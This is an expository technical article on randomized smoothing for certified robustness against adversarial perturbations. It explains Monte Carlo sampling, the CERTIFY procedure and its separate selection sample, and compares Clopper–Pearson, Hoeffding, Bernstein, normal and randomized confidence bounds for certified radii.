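# Monte Carlo estimation, abstention and sampling cost in smoothed classifiers

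## Why a smoothed classifier has to be sampled

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and returns the class predicted most often. A theorem then converts that class's share of the predictions into a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. The theorem requires the exact share over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Practitioners estimate it from a finite sample instead, so every certified distance has some chance of being wrong, and most of the method's computation goes into keeping that chance small.

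Given an image that a neural network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a change so small that the picture looks the same to a person, yet the network assigns it to another class. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations. Researchers have proposed many heuristic defences against them, and stronger attacks have broken most of these, which is the main reason for wanting a proof that a defence works. Here the size of a perturbation means its Euclidean (L2) length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input's coordinates. For an image, the coordinates are the colour values of the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels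 each.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The ordinary model is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to output when Gaussian noise disturbs the input x:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation on the right means that every coordinate receives its own independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The user chooses σ, the noise level, once and uses it for all inputs. A higher σ allows larger certificates but obscures more of the image, so f makes more mistakes. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194.

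Two probabilities describe the vote. The top-class probability, p_A, is the chance that f returns the most likely class on a noisy copy of x, and the runner-up probability, p_B, is the largest chance of any other class. Both are determined exactly by f, x and σ, so the definition of g involves no sampling, although every practical use of g requires it.

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation shorter than

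R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Given a probability, Φ⁻¹ returns the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal variable falls with that probability. The table gives a few values, and its last column uses the shorter form of the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), explained below.

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
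|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.84 | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| 0.977 | about 2 | about 1.0 |
| 0.9987 | about 3 | about 1.5 |

The radius rises more steeply with the vote share p_A when p_A is close to 1. Raising p_A from 0.977 to 0.9987 adds as much radius as raising it from 0.5 to 0.84, and the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

The formula for R includes a factor of one half because a perturbation can lower the top class's probability and raise the runner-up's at the same time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that, for Gaussian noise, a perturbation of length r can lower a class's probability p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and raise it to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the top class can therefore fall by at most r/σ while the runner-up rises by at most r/σ. The gap between them starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) and shrinks by at most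 2r/σ, so it cannot close before r reaches R.

Most work uses the shorter form. The runner-up can never hold more than everything the top class leaves over, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, and putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B is safe. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula collapses to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

which is positive only when p_A exceeds one half. With two classes the two forms agree. With more, the short form can give a smaller radius than the full one but never a larger one. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes the substitution as common in the literature.

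The theorem assumes nothing about f, including its architecture and training, so f can be as large as the user is able to run. The theorem also remains valid when a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B. Without this second property, an estimate would be useless, because no finite sample gives the exact value of p_A.

### Why the probabilities have no formula

The probability that f returns class c is the share of the Gaussian cloud around x that falls in the region where f outputs c. This can be calculated by hand for a two-class linear classifier f(x) = sign(wᵀx + b), where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. Noise shifts the score wᵀx + b by wᵀε, which is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Hence p_A = Φ(|wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖)). Substituting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from x to the decision boundary.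 Cohen and colleagues include this case as a check on their theorem. Smoothing gains nothing here, because g and f agree everywhere.

No such calculation is possible for a neural network. The network is easy to evaluate at a single point, but its class regions have no description simple enough to integrate a Gaussian over, and for the image above the integral would run over 150,528 dimensions. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the lack of a closed form among the method's major drawbacks.

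Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a network violates a given property is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of search problems, such as counting all the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, and #P-complete problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP. The paper also gives an exact counting algorithm, which repeatedly halves the input region until a verification program can show that each piece contains only violations or none. On a toy network with two inputs, each on a grid of step 0.01, the algorithm found 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7 percent. However, its running time grows so fast that it is impractical for even moderately large networks.

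A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be feasible for a particular network. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) make this point in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, after noting that the #P result extends to probabilities of network outputs in general. Their program computes lower and upper bounds on such a probability that are certain to hold, and they argue that these bounds are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. In a case study of aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, the program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program.

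Computing a smoothed classifier's probabilities without sampling gets harder as the number of inputs grows. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) handle Gaussian input noise by cutting the input space into boxes, proving for as many boxes as possible that the output is entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable, and adding up the boxes' Gaussian probabilities. With uniform cutting, the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues avoid many of these boxes by cutting along the decision boundary, but their benchmarks are still small control problems, including collision avoidance and a rocket lander. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) split cases on the network's internal units instead of its inputs, which let them scale up to classifiers for the small images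 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets.

Methods that give exact or certain answers currently depend on the network's internal structure, though they may well become more widely applicable in time. As Wang and Tsiotras acknowledge, sampling works on arbitrary networks and can reach higher confidence with more samples. Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a dataset of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. At that scale, sampling is the practical choice. If the noise can take only a small number of values, one can instead run f on every possible noisy copy and count the results, as Voráček notes, but Gaussian noise can take infinitely many values.

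### Votes as coin tosses

Sampling turns the integral into a much older problem, estimating the bias of a coin. For a fixed class c, each trial consists of drawing one noise vector, adding it to x, running f on the result, and noting whether the output is c. However complicated the network is, a trial has only two outcomes, and the output is c with a fixed, unknown probability p. Each trial takes one forward pass of f, and the computation needed for sampling is usually counted in forward passes.

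With n independent noise draws, the number K of votes for c follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The observed share K/n has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). This standard deviation does not depend on the number of pixels or layers, which is why sampling works where exact integration fails. A bigger network takes more compute per sample, but it does not need more samples to reach the same precision at the same p.

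The certification procedure chooses a class from one sample, then estimates that class's probability from a separate sample. Using the same sample for both would favour classes that came up more often by chance, and the winning class's count would no longer follow a binomial distribution.

A radius estimated from a small sample can be far off. Suppose p_A = 0.84, which supports a radius of about 0.99σ. In 100 forward passes, the top class will typically get between 77 and 91 votes, and putting the raw vote share straight into the formula would give a radius anywhere from 0.74σ to 1.34σ. With 100,000 forward passes, the result would be within about 0.01σ of the correct value.

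The raw share can greatly overstate the radius when the true probability p_A is close to 1. If p_A is 0.99, the supported radius is 2.33σ, but the chance that all 100 copies vote for the top class is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. When they do, the raw share is exactly 1 and the formula returns an infinite radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls the statistical correction essential because, without a confidence bound, the certificate is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples and may overstate the radius at any finite number. The correction replaces the raw share with a lower confidence bound, a number computed from the sample that lies at or below the true probability with a specified high probability.

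Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced the scheme under the name PixelDP, and it included sampling with confidence bounds from the start. They derived their guarantee from differential privacy, which limits how much a randomized computation can reveal about any one entry in its data, and treated pixels as the entries. Their main procedure averaged the network's class scores over the noise draws and bounded the error with general inequalities for averages. In an appendix they counted votes instead, which let them use the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard binomial confidence bound, and certify more of the test images. Cohen and colleagues kept the votes but replaced the privacy argument with one that gives the larger radius stated above. This combination is still in use. *Double Down on Defense*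 (2026), for example, applies it to perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that let a program recognise altered copies of an image.

### Prediction and certification

Prediction with a smoothed classifier g means finding the class that g returns at x. Certification also requires finding a radius around x within which g provably returns that same class.

Prediction only requires identifying the most probable class, while certification also requires estimating its probability. If the top class has probability 0.84 and the runner-up 0.1, a modest number of votes will separate them. Raising the top probability to 0.977 would leave the prediction unchanged but double the certified radius. Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 25 noise draws were enough to pick out the top label in practice, while a certificate typically took 300. Cohen and colleagues later made predictions on ImageNet with as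 few as 100 forward passes per image but used 100,000 to estimate p_A for a certificate, which Voráček gives as the usual number.

Either procedure may also abstain, returning no class or no radius, if the votes are inconclusive. The prediction procedure uses a statistical test on the votes to decide whether to abstain. The user sets the failure probability α in advance, customarily to 0.001. Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction procedure either returns g(x) or abstains. They also show that, with probability at least 1 − α, any class and radius the certification procedure returns are correct, meaning that g gives that class everywhere within that radius.

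The probability in "with probability at least 1 − α" is over the noise draws only, with the image, the network and σ all fixed. If the whole certification procedure were run on one image many times with fresh noise, the radius would vary a little from run to run, and with α = 0.001, at most one run in a thousand would make a false claim in the long run. This does not mean that 99.9 percent of images are robust, or that 99.9 percent of the perturbations inside the radius are harmless. If the certificate is correct, all perturbations inside the radius are harmless. The theorem always holds, so a false claim can only come from overestimating p_A. Even an overestimate does not always produce a false claim, since a particular g may be robust well beyond the radius that p_A supports.

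The confidence level 1 − α describes how often the procedure is right over repeated use, not the probability that a certificate already issued is correct. The claim "g returns this class everywhere within 0.5 of this image" is either true or false. Voráček stresses that confidence intervals provide no guarantee after the fact for any individual estimate.

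## The certification procedure: one sample to choose the class, another to measure it

A certificate requires identifying the top class in the votes, bounding its probability from below, and bounding the probability of every other class from above. CERTIFY, the six-step procedure that Cohen and colleagues designed to do this, takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, an input x, two sample sizes n0 and n, and the failure probability α.

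1. Draw n0 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class. This is the selection sample.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the guess, ĉ.
3. Draw n fresh noisy copies and run f on each. This is the estimation sample.
4. Count K, the number of fresh votes for ĉ.
5. From K, n and α, compute a lower confidence bound L on the probability that f returns ĉ.
6. If L is above 1/2, return ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

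The routine takes about ten lines in the code that Microsoft distributes. CERTIFY does not use the selection votes after step 2. It also does not use how the remaining fresh votes divide among the other classes, and takes 1 − L as the upper bound for each of them. L therefore has to exceed 1/2, and an input whose top class has less than half the votes gets no certificate.

Suppose σ = 0.5, n0 = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and 98 of the 100 selection votes for a photograph are for "dog", so the guess is "dog". Of the 100,000 fresh votes, 99,000 are also for "dog". The raw share of 0.99 would give a radius of 2.33σ, but the lower confidence bound is about 0.989, so CERTIFY returns "dog" with a radius of about 2.29σ, or 1.145. The statistical correction reduces the radius by less than 2 percent. If only 50,400 of the fresh votes had been for "dog", that would still have been a majority,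 but the bound would have been about 0.499 and CERTIFY would have abstained. At these settings, a class needs about 50,490 of the fresh votes to get any certificate.

Once the guess is fixed, K is the only random quantity. Horváth, Müller and colleagues use this in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) to derive the distribution of radii that CERTIFY can return for a given true probability. If that probability is 0.99, about 95 percent of runs give a radius between 2.27σ and 2.31σ, slightly below the 2.33σ that the theorem supports.

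The denominator in step 5 must be the number of copies drawn. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits the released code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that filters f's predictions by confidence. For images, that code replaces n with the number of predictions that remain after filtering. The bound then applies to the class's share of the remaining predictions, but the Gaussian theorem is about its share of all noisy copies. Suppose 54 percent of all copies go to ĉ, 6 percent go to one other class, and the filter removes the rest. The share of ĉ among the remaining predictions is 0.9, which would give a radius of 1.28σ. The theorem supports only 0.83σ, even in its full form with a separate runner-up probability.

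### The usual settings

The example uses Cohen and colleagues' default sample sizes and α. The two-stage scheme is still used in 2026, often with a much smaller estimation sample. *Double Down on Defense* applies it to image matching, and *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to language models that detect attacks in network traffic. Both keep α at 0.001. The last column of the table gives the share of all forward passes used to choose the class.

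| Work | Task | n0 | n | Share for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| *Double Down on Defense* | Image matching | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* | ImageNet | 50 | 1,950 | 2.5% |
| *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* | Network traffic | 20 | 200 | 9% |

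The estimation sample varies by a factor of 500 across these works, and the selection sample only by a factor of five.

### Why the votes are not reused

The procedure draws a second sample because the votes that picked the winning class tend to overstate its probability. The winner of a vote has usually had some luck. If f returns each of two classes with probability exactly 1/2, the leading class gets 54 of 100 votes on average, but that same class would average only 50 in a fresh 100.

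Any certificate at such a tie would be false, because neither class has a majority. At the usual settings, each class has a chance of about α of getting the 50,490 votes needed to raise its bound above 1/2. With separate samples, CERTIFY chooses one class before it draws the estimation votes, so the chance of a false certificate is about α. If it reused a single sample for both steps, it would certify whichever class reached 50,490 votes. The two classes cannot both reach that count, so their chances add, and the chance of a false certificate would be about 2α.

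Using the same sample for both steps makes almost no difference when one class is well ahead, because that class would win almost any sample. Even with more than two classes, the error rate cannot exceed 2α as long as a certificate requires a bound above 1/2. A class's chance of reaching the threshold falls so steeply as its probability drops below 1/2 that splitting the same total probability among several classes makes a false certificate less likely.

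Some recent work reuses the votes. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to replace the sampling and compares it with a reference method that, as described, picks the top class and bounds its probability using the same votes. Doubling the error rate would hardly matter at α = 0.001, but the main comparison sets α to 0.25, and at that level an input at an exact two-way tie would get a false certificate about half the time. The problem affects only inputs very close to a tie. With the 10,000 samples used in that comparison, the extra error nearly vanishes once the top class's probability reaches 0.51.

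One can reuse the votes safely by making the bound stricter. The general method computes a bound for each of the k classes and allows each bound a failure probability of α/k. The chance that any of the k bounds is too high is then at most k × α/k = α, so the user may pick the class with the most votes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each bound may fail with a probability of at most one in a million. In the example above, this would reduce the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ. The radius shrinks more when the votes are nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 agree, it falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

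These losses are modest because the bound changes slowly as α shrinks. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and certified at a given radius, was not very sensitive to α. Voráček considers the role of α rather minor for Euclidean perturbations.

Using the same sample for both steps at most doubles the error rate, so halving α makes it safe for any number of classes. A separate selection sample still usually gives a narrower gap between the raw share and the bound for the same number of forward passes. That gap is roughly proportional to z/√n, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001 and 3.29 for α = 0.0005. Halving α therefore widens the gap by about 6.5 percent, while setting aside 100 of 100,100 copies for selection widens it by 0.05 percent. Reusing the sample gives the narrower gap only when selection would take more than about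 12 percent of the forward passes, and none of the works in the table reaches that level.

### The proof of the guarantee

CERTIFY returns a false answer with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues state this guarantee as Proposition 2.

Once the selection sample is fixed, the guess ĉ is a fixed class, right or wrong, and f returns it with some true probability p. Because the estimation noise is independent of the selection noise, K follows the binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. The lower confidence bound L is therefore at or below p with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every class the selection sample could produce, so it also holds when the selection sample is random. Reusing the selection votes to compute K would break the proof, because K would no longer be independent of the choice of ĉ.

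Suppose that L ≤ p and that CERTIFY returns an answer, which means L > 1/2. Then p > 1/2, so ĉ is the top class, and all other classes together have probability at most 1 − L. By the robustness theorem, with L as p_A and 1 − L as p_B, g returns ĉ for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(L). CERTIFY can therefore return a false answer only if L > p, which happens with probability at most α.

The guarantee holds even if the guess ĉ is wrong. If ĉ is not the top class, its probability p is at most 1/2, because two classes cannot both have more than half. CERTIFY returns ĉ only if L is above 1/2, and therefore above p, which again has probability at most α. Otherwise it abstains. For most wrong guesses, the actual risk of returning ĉ is far below α. A class with p = 0.4 would average 40,000 votes out of 100,000, more than 60 standard deviations below the 50,490 it needs.

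The rate of false certificates stays at or below α however ĉ is chosen, provided the choice does not depend on the estimation votes. One could run f once on the image without noise, or even pick a class at random. A poor choice wastes the estimation sample and leads to an abstention that a better choice might have avoided.

### How small the selection sample can be

The choice of n0 is therefore a question of efficiency. Cohen and colleagues observed that f tends to give most of its votes to the top class, and concluded that n0 can be very small. They also observed that the remaining votes typically go to a single runner-up, so a difficult input can reasonably be modeled with two classes. The table gives the chance that the selection sample picks the wrong one of the two, with ties broken at random.

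| p_A | Radius supported | n0 = 1 | n0 = 20 | n0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.13σ | 45% | 33% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 40% | 19% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 0.52σ | 30% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.84 | 0.99σ | 16% | 0.03% | practically 0 |

A single selection vote is clearly too few. Even at p_A = 0.84, it would pick the wrong class for one input in six, and those inputs would lose a certified radius of nearly σ. With 100 votes, wrong guesses are common only for inputs whose radius would have been very small at best. Certified accuracy at larger radii is unaffected, because 100 votes, or even 20, will almost always identify the top class of an input with a large radius.

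Whether n0 is too small also depends on n. With n = 200, as in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a class needs about 123 votes, or 61.5 percent, before its bound exceeds 1/2. The procedure would therefore abstain on most inputs at p_A = 0.6 even if the guess were always right, so 20 selection votes are reasonable for such a small estimation sample. With n = 100,000, slightly more than 50 percent of the votes is enough. Keeping n0 at 20 would then make the procedure abstain on about a fifth of the inputs at p_A = 0.6 because the guess was wrong, and nearly all of these could have been certified with the right guess.

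At that scale, extra selection votes add little computation. Going from 20 to 100 votes adds 80 forward passes to more than 100,000 and removes most of those losses. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 1 percent to the computation and cuts the rate of wrong guesses at p_A = 0.55 from 16 percent to under 0.1 percent, although the certificates it recovers are so small that few users would miss them. In its version of an earlier method that adapts the sample size to each input, *RRISE* sets the first batch to 1 percent of the maximum budget or 100 copies, whichever is larger. This gives 100 copies for every budget it tests, from 500 to 10,000.

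## Lower confidence bounds for a vote share

Of the n fresh votes, k go to the chosen class ĉ. In step 5 of CERTIFY, Cohen and colleagues compute L, the lower confidence bound on that class's true probability p, from k. They use the 1934 Clopper–Pearson bound, which *RRISE* still uses in 2026.

### Inverting the binomial tail

Every candidate value of p implies a probability of getting k votes or more:

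P(K ≥ k) = Σ (n choose j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

This tail probability rises from 0 to 1 as p does, so reaching k votes is very unlikely when p is low. The Clopper–Pearson method rules out every p at which the tail probability is below α. L is the smallest remaining p, where the tail probability equals α.

Suppose ĉ gets 99 of 100 votes and α = 0.001. If p were 0.9, the chance of 99 or more votes would be about 0.0003, so the method rules out 0.9. If p were 0.95, the chance would be 0.037, so 0.95 remains possible. The chance reaches 0.001 at p = 0.911, so L = 0.911 and the radius is 1.35σ.

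The bound is valid because L exceeds the true p only when the count K is so high that its tail probability at p is below α. If k* is the smallest such count, the bound is wrong exactly when K ≥ k*, which has probability below α by the choice of k*. This argument holds for every n and p and assumes only that K is binomial. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out that users can often be sure the binomial describes their data accurately, which is unusual among statistical models. This is especially true of smoothing, where the user's own program makes the independent noise draws.

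Software does not need to add up the terms of the sum. Imagine drawing n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The number of draws below p is binomial, and at least k of them fall below p exactly when the kth smallest does. The kth smallest follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so the tail probability equals that distribution's cumulative probability at p. The bound is therefore a quantile:

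L = Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1).

When all n votes agree, the tail has only one term, pⁿ, and solving pⁿ = α gives L = α^(1/n). For 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, L is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. If ĉ gets no votes, L is 0.

Cohen and colleagues compute L by calling `proportion_confint` from the Python library statsmodels with the argument `alpha=2*alpha`. The routine returns a two-sided interval and divides its error probability equally between the two ends. The code uses only the lower end, so it doubles α to get a lower bound that fails with probability at most α. Without the doubling, the bound would fail with probability at most α/2, which is still valid but slightly more conservative than necessary. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this would reduce the radius from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

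### Coverage

The coverage of a lower bound L at a given p is the probability that L ≤ p when p is the true value. Thulin explains that calling the Clopper–Pearson method "exact" means its coverage is at least 1 − α for every p. Voráček stresses that its coverage is usually higher than that, so the certificates are weaker than the votes could support.

The excess arises because the vote count is a whole number from 0 to n, so L can take only n + 1 values. As the true p rises from one of these values to the next, the same counts make L too high, but they become more likely, so the failure probability climbs towards α. When p reaches the next value, the lowest of those counts no longer makes L too high, and the failure probability drops.

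Voráček gives an example with n = 2 and α = 0.05. The bound is 0 after no votes for the class, 0.025 after one vote and 0.224 after two. The table shows the coverage at four true probabilities.

| True p | Counts that make L too high | Failure probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 or 2 | 0.040 | 0.960 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0.22 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| 0.50 | none | 0 | 1 |

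For any p above 0.224, L never exceeds p, so the coverage is 1 rather than the required 0.95. In general, the coverage is 1 for every p above α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, this threshold is about 0.933 for 100 votes and 0.99993 for 100,000.

Away from that end, the waste is small in large samples. With 100,000 votes and p near 0.99, the actual failure probability varies between about 0.0009 and 0.001. Similarly, Thulin's expansion gives the two-sided interval an expected length of 2z√(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n plus smaller terms, where z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level. The first term reflects ordinary sampling error. The second, the width of a single vote, is roughly the length added by making the interval exact.

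No deterministic rule whose bound never falls as the count rises can give a higher bound than Clopper–Pearson. If such a rule gave a higher bound at a count k, and the true p lay between the two bounds, the rule would be wrong for every count from k upwards. At that p, such counts have probability above α, so its error rate would exceed α. In the two-sided case, Thulin lists several exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. They are shorter because they divide the error unequally between the two ends, which is impossible for a one-sided bound. Each also has some awkward property, such as splitting into two separate pieces or giving a 90 percent interval that is not contained in the 95 percent one.

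### Bounds from general inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound. It applies to the average of any n independent quantities between 0 and 1, and it says that the average exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to α gives

L = k/n − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the formula subtracts 0.0059 from every vote share. It allows for the largest variance possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, which is 1/4. Each vote has variance p(1 − p), which is far smaller when p is close to 1.

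Bernstein-type inequalities take the variance into account. The empirical version estimates it from the sample:

L = k/n − √(2V ln(2/α)/n) − 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the votes. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, recommends such bounds for averages of the network's class scores, because they are tighter than Hoeffding's when the scores vary little. Liang prints ln(1/α) in the formula, but the usual form has ln(2/α), since the estimated variance can be wrong as well as the average.

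The next table applies these bounds to the same counts, with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. It also includes the textbook normal approximation. Each entry is a radius in units of σ.

| Votes for ĉ | Raw share | Clopper–Pearson | Normal | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.253 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| 99,000 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| 99,990 | 3.72 | 3.49 | 3.54 | 3.35 | 2.51 |
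| 100,000 | infinite | 3.81 | infinite | 3.57 | 2.52 |

With 60,000 unanimous votes, Hoeffding's lower bound L is about 0.9941 and Clopper–Pearson's is 0.99993. The bounds differ by less than 0.006, but switching from Hoeffding to Clopper–Pearson increases the radius by about half, with no extra forward passes.

On the same votes and at the same confidence level, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is always at least as high as Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the tail probability that Clopper–Pearson computes exactly, so Clopper–Pearson also rules out any p that Hoeffding rules out. General inequalities such as Hoeffding's are still useful for class scores, which are not binomial. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) mentions both approaches as ways to bound the class probabilities.

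The columns diverge because the gap between the vote share and the bound doesn't always shrink at the same rate. Voráček describes two regimes, which depend on np(1 − p), roughly the expected number of votes for other classes when p is near 1.

- When np(1 − p) is much larger than 1, the gap is of order √(p(1 − p) ln(1/α)/n). Four times as many votes halve it.
- When np(1 − p) is about 1, the gap is of order ln(1/α)/n. Four times as many votes reduce it to a quarter.

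When all n votes agree, the lower confidence bound L is α^(1/n), so the gap between the observed share and L is 1 − α^(1/n). This is almost exactly ln(1/α)/n, or 6.9/n at α = 0.001. Increasing n from 100,000 to 400,000 shrinks the gap from 0.000069 to 0.000017 for unanimous votes, and from 0.0048 to 0.0024 at a 60 percent share. The radius still grows slowly, because Φ⁻¹(L) is large only when L is very close to 1.

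The empirical Bernstein bound subtracts two terms, one for each regime. Hoeffding's gap shrinks like 1/√n in both, so Hoeffding's bound would need about 724 million unanimous votes to give the radius of 3.81σ that Clopper–Pearson gives with 100,000.

### Why the normal approximation fails near 1

The normal approximation treats the vote share as normally distributed and estimates its standard deviation from the sample:

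L = k/n − z√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n), with z = 3.09 for α = 0.001.

The normal approximation agrees with Clopper–Pearson to three figures in the first two rows of the table, but with 99,990 votes it gives a larger radius. If the votes are unanimous, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so L is 1 and the radius is infinite.

Large samples do not remove this problem. Suppose there are 100,000 votes and the nominal failure probability is 0.001. If the true p is 0.999, about 100 votes are expected for other classes, and the normal bound exceeds p with probability about 0.003. At p = 0.9999, about 10 such votes are expected, and the probability rises to about 0.01. At p = 0.99999, the true probability supports a radius of 4.26σ, but about 37 percent of samples are unanimous, and each gives an infinite radius.

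Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) note in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, for any fixed n, the coverage falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. They also show that the coverage can fall abruptly as the sample grows. For a two-sided 95 percent interval and p = 0.005, which by symmetry behaves like 0.995, the coverage is 0.945 with 591 trials and 0.792 with 592. The coverage drops because, at 592 trials, the interval computed from exactly one success becomes just too short to contain 0.005, and the probability of exactly one success is about 15 percent.

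Textbooks often allow the normal approximation when np(1 − p) is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that users cannot check this condition, because p is unknown, and that meeting it does not guarantee good coverage. In smoothing, inputs with the largest radii are the most likely to violate the condition.

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse to zero width by computing the standard deviation at each candidate p instead of at the observed share. Brown and colleagues recommend it for small samples, where it performs well on average. Its coverage can still fall below 1 − α at particular values of p, and for near-unanimous votes it doesn't give a larger certified radius than Clopper–Pearson. After n unanimous votes, the one-sided Wilson bound is n/(n + z²), which gives a radius of 3.73σ for 100,000 votes, compared with 3.81σ for Clopper–Pearson.

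A normal approximation is more reasonable for planning than for issuing certificates. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, use one to predict how the average radius changes with n, because Clopper–Pearson has no simple formula for most counts. Their derivation assumes p_A stays a fixed distance away from 1. According to the paper, one step of the approximation introduces an error of at most 0.0006 in the average bound when p_A = 0.95 and n = 1,000.

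### The randomized bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound is looser than its allowed failure probability requires because the vote count can only be a whole number. Voráček removes this slack by adding a random number to the calculation, an idea that goes back to W. L. Stevens in 1950. Voráček's paper calls the range from u to 1 the "upper" interval. Smoothing uses u, the left end of that interval, as the lower bound L.

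The method draws w uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the votes. It then solves

P(K > k) + w·P(K = k) = α

for p, and the solution is L. If no p below 1 brings the left side up to α, L is 1. Ordinary Clopper–Pearson is the case w = 1, which counts the full probability of the observed outcome. At w = 0 the equation gives the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes. Values in between move L smoothly from one to the other, so the draw is worth at most one extra vote. Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, describes the same construction as adding a uniform random number to the count, which turns a whole number into a continuous quantity.

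The coverage is now exactly 1 − α at every p strictly between 0 and 1. For a given p, exactly one count a satisfies P(K > a) ≤ α < P(K ≥ a). The bound exceeds p for every count above a and for no count below a. At a, it exceeds p only when w is at most (α − P(K > a))/P(K = a). The probability that the bound exceeds p is therefore P(K > a) plus this fraction times P(K = a), which equals α.

In the example with two votes and α = 0.05, the ordinary bound never fails at p = 0.5. The randomized bound fails when both votes go to the class (probability 0.25) and w is at most 0.2 (probability 0.2), so it fails with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which equals α.

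Voráček also proves that the randomized bound is optimal. Among all methods that use n votes and have coverage of at least 1 − α, it has the highest probability of ruling out any given value below the true p. Therefore, no valid method based on n votes has a better chance of certifying any given radius that p supports.

The proof treats the bound as a test of q against p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test with a given error rate rejects q when the likelihood ratio of p to q is large. This ratio rises with the vote count, so the best test rejects q for high counts and decides at random at the borderline count. The randomized bound performs this test, which is the same for every p above q. The bound is optimal on average over votes and random draws, assuming a fixed n and hard votes. Using class scores or choosing the sample size during sampling might still improve on it.

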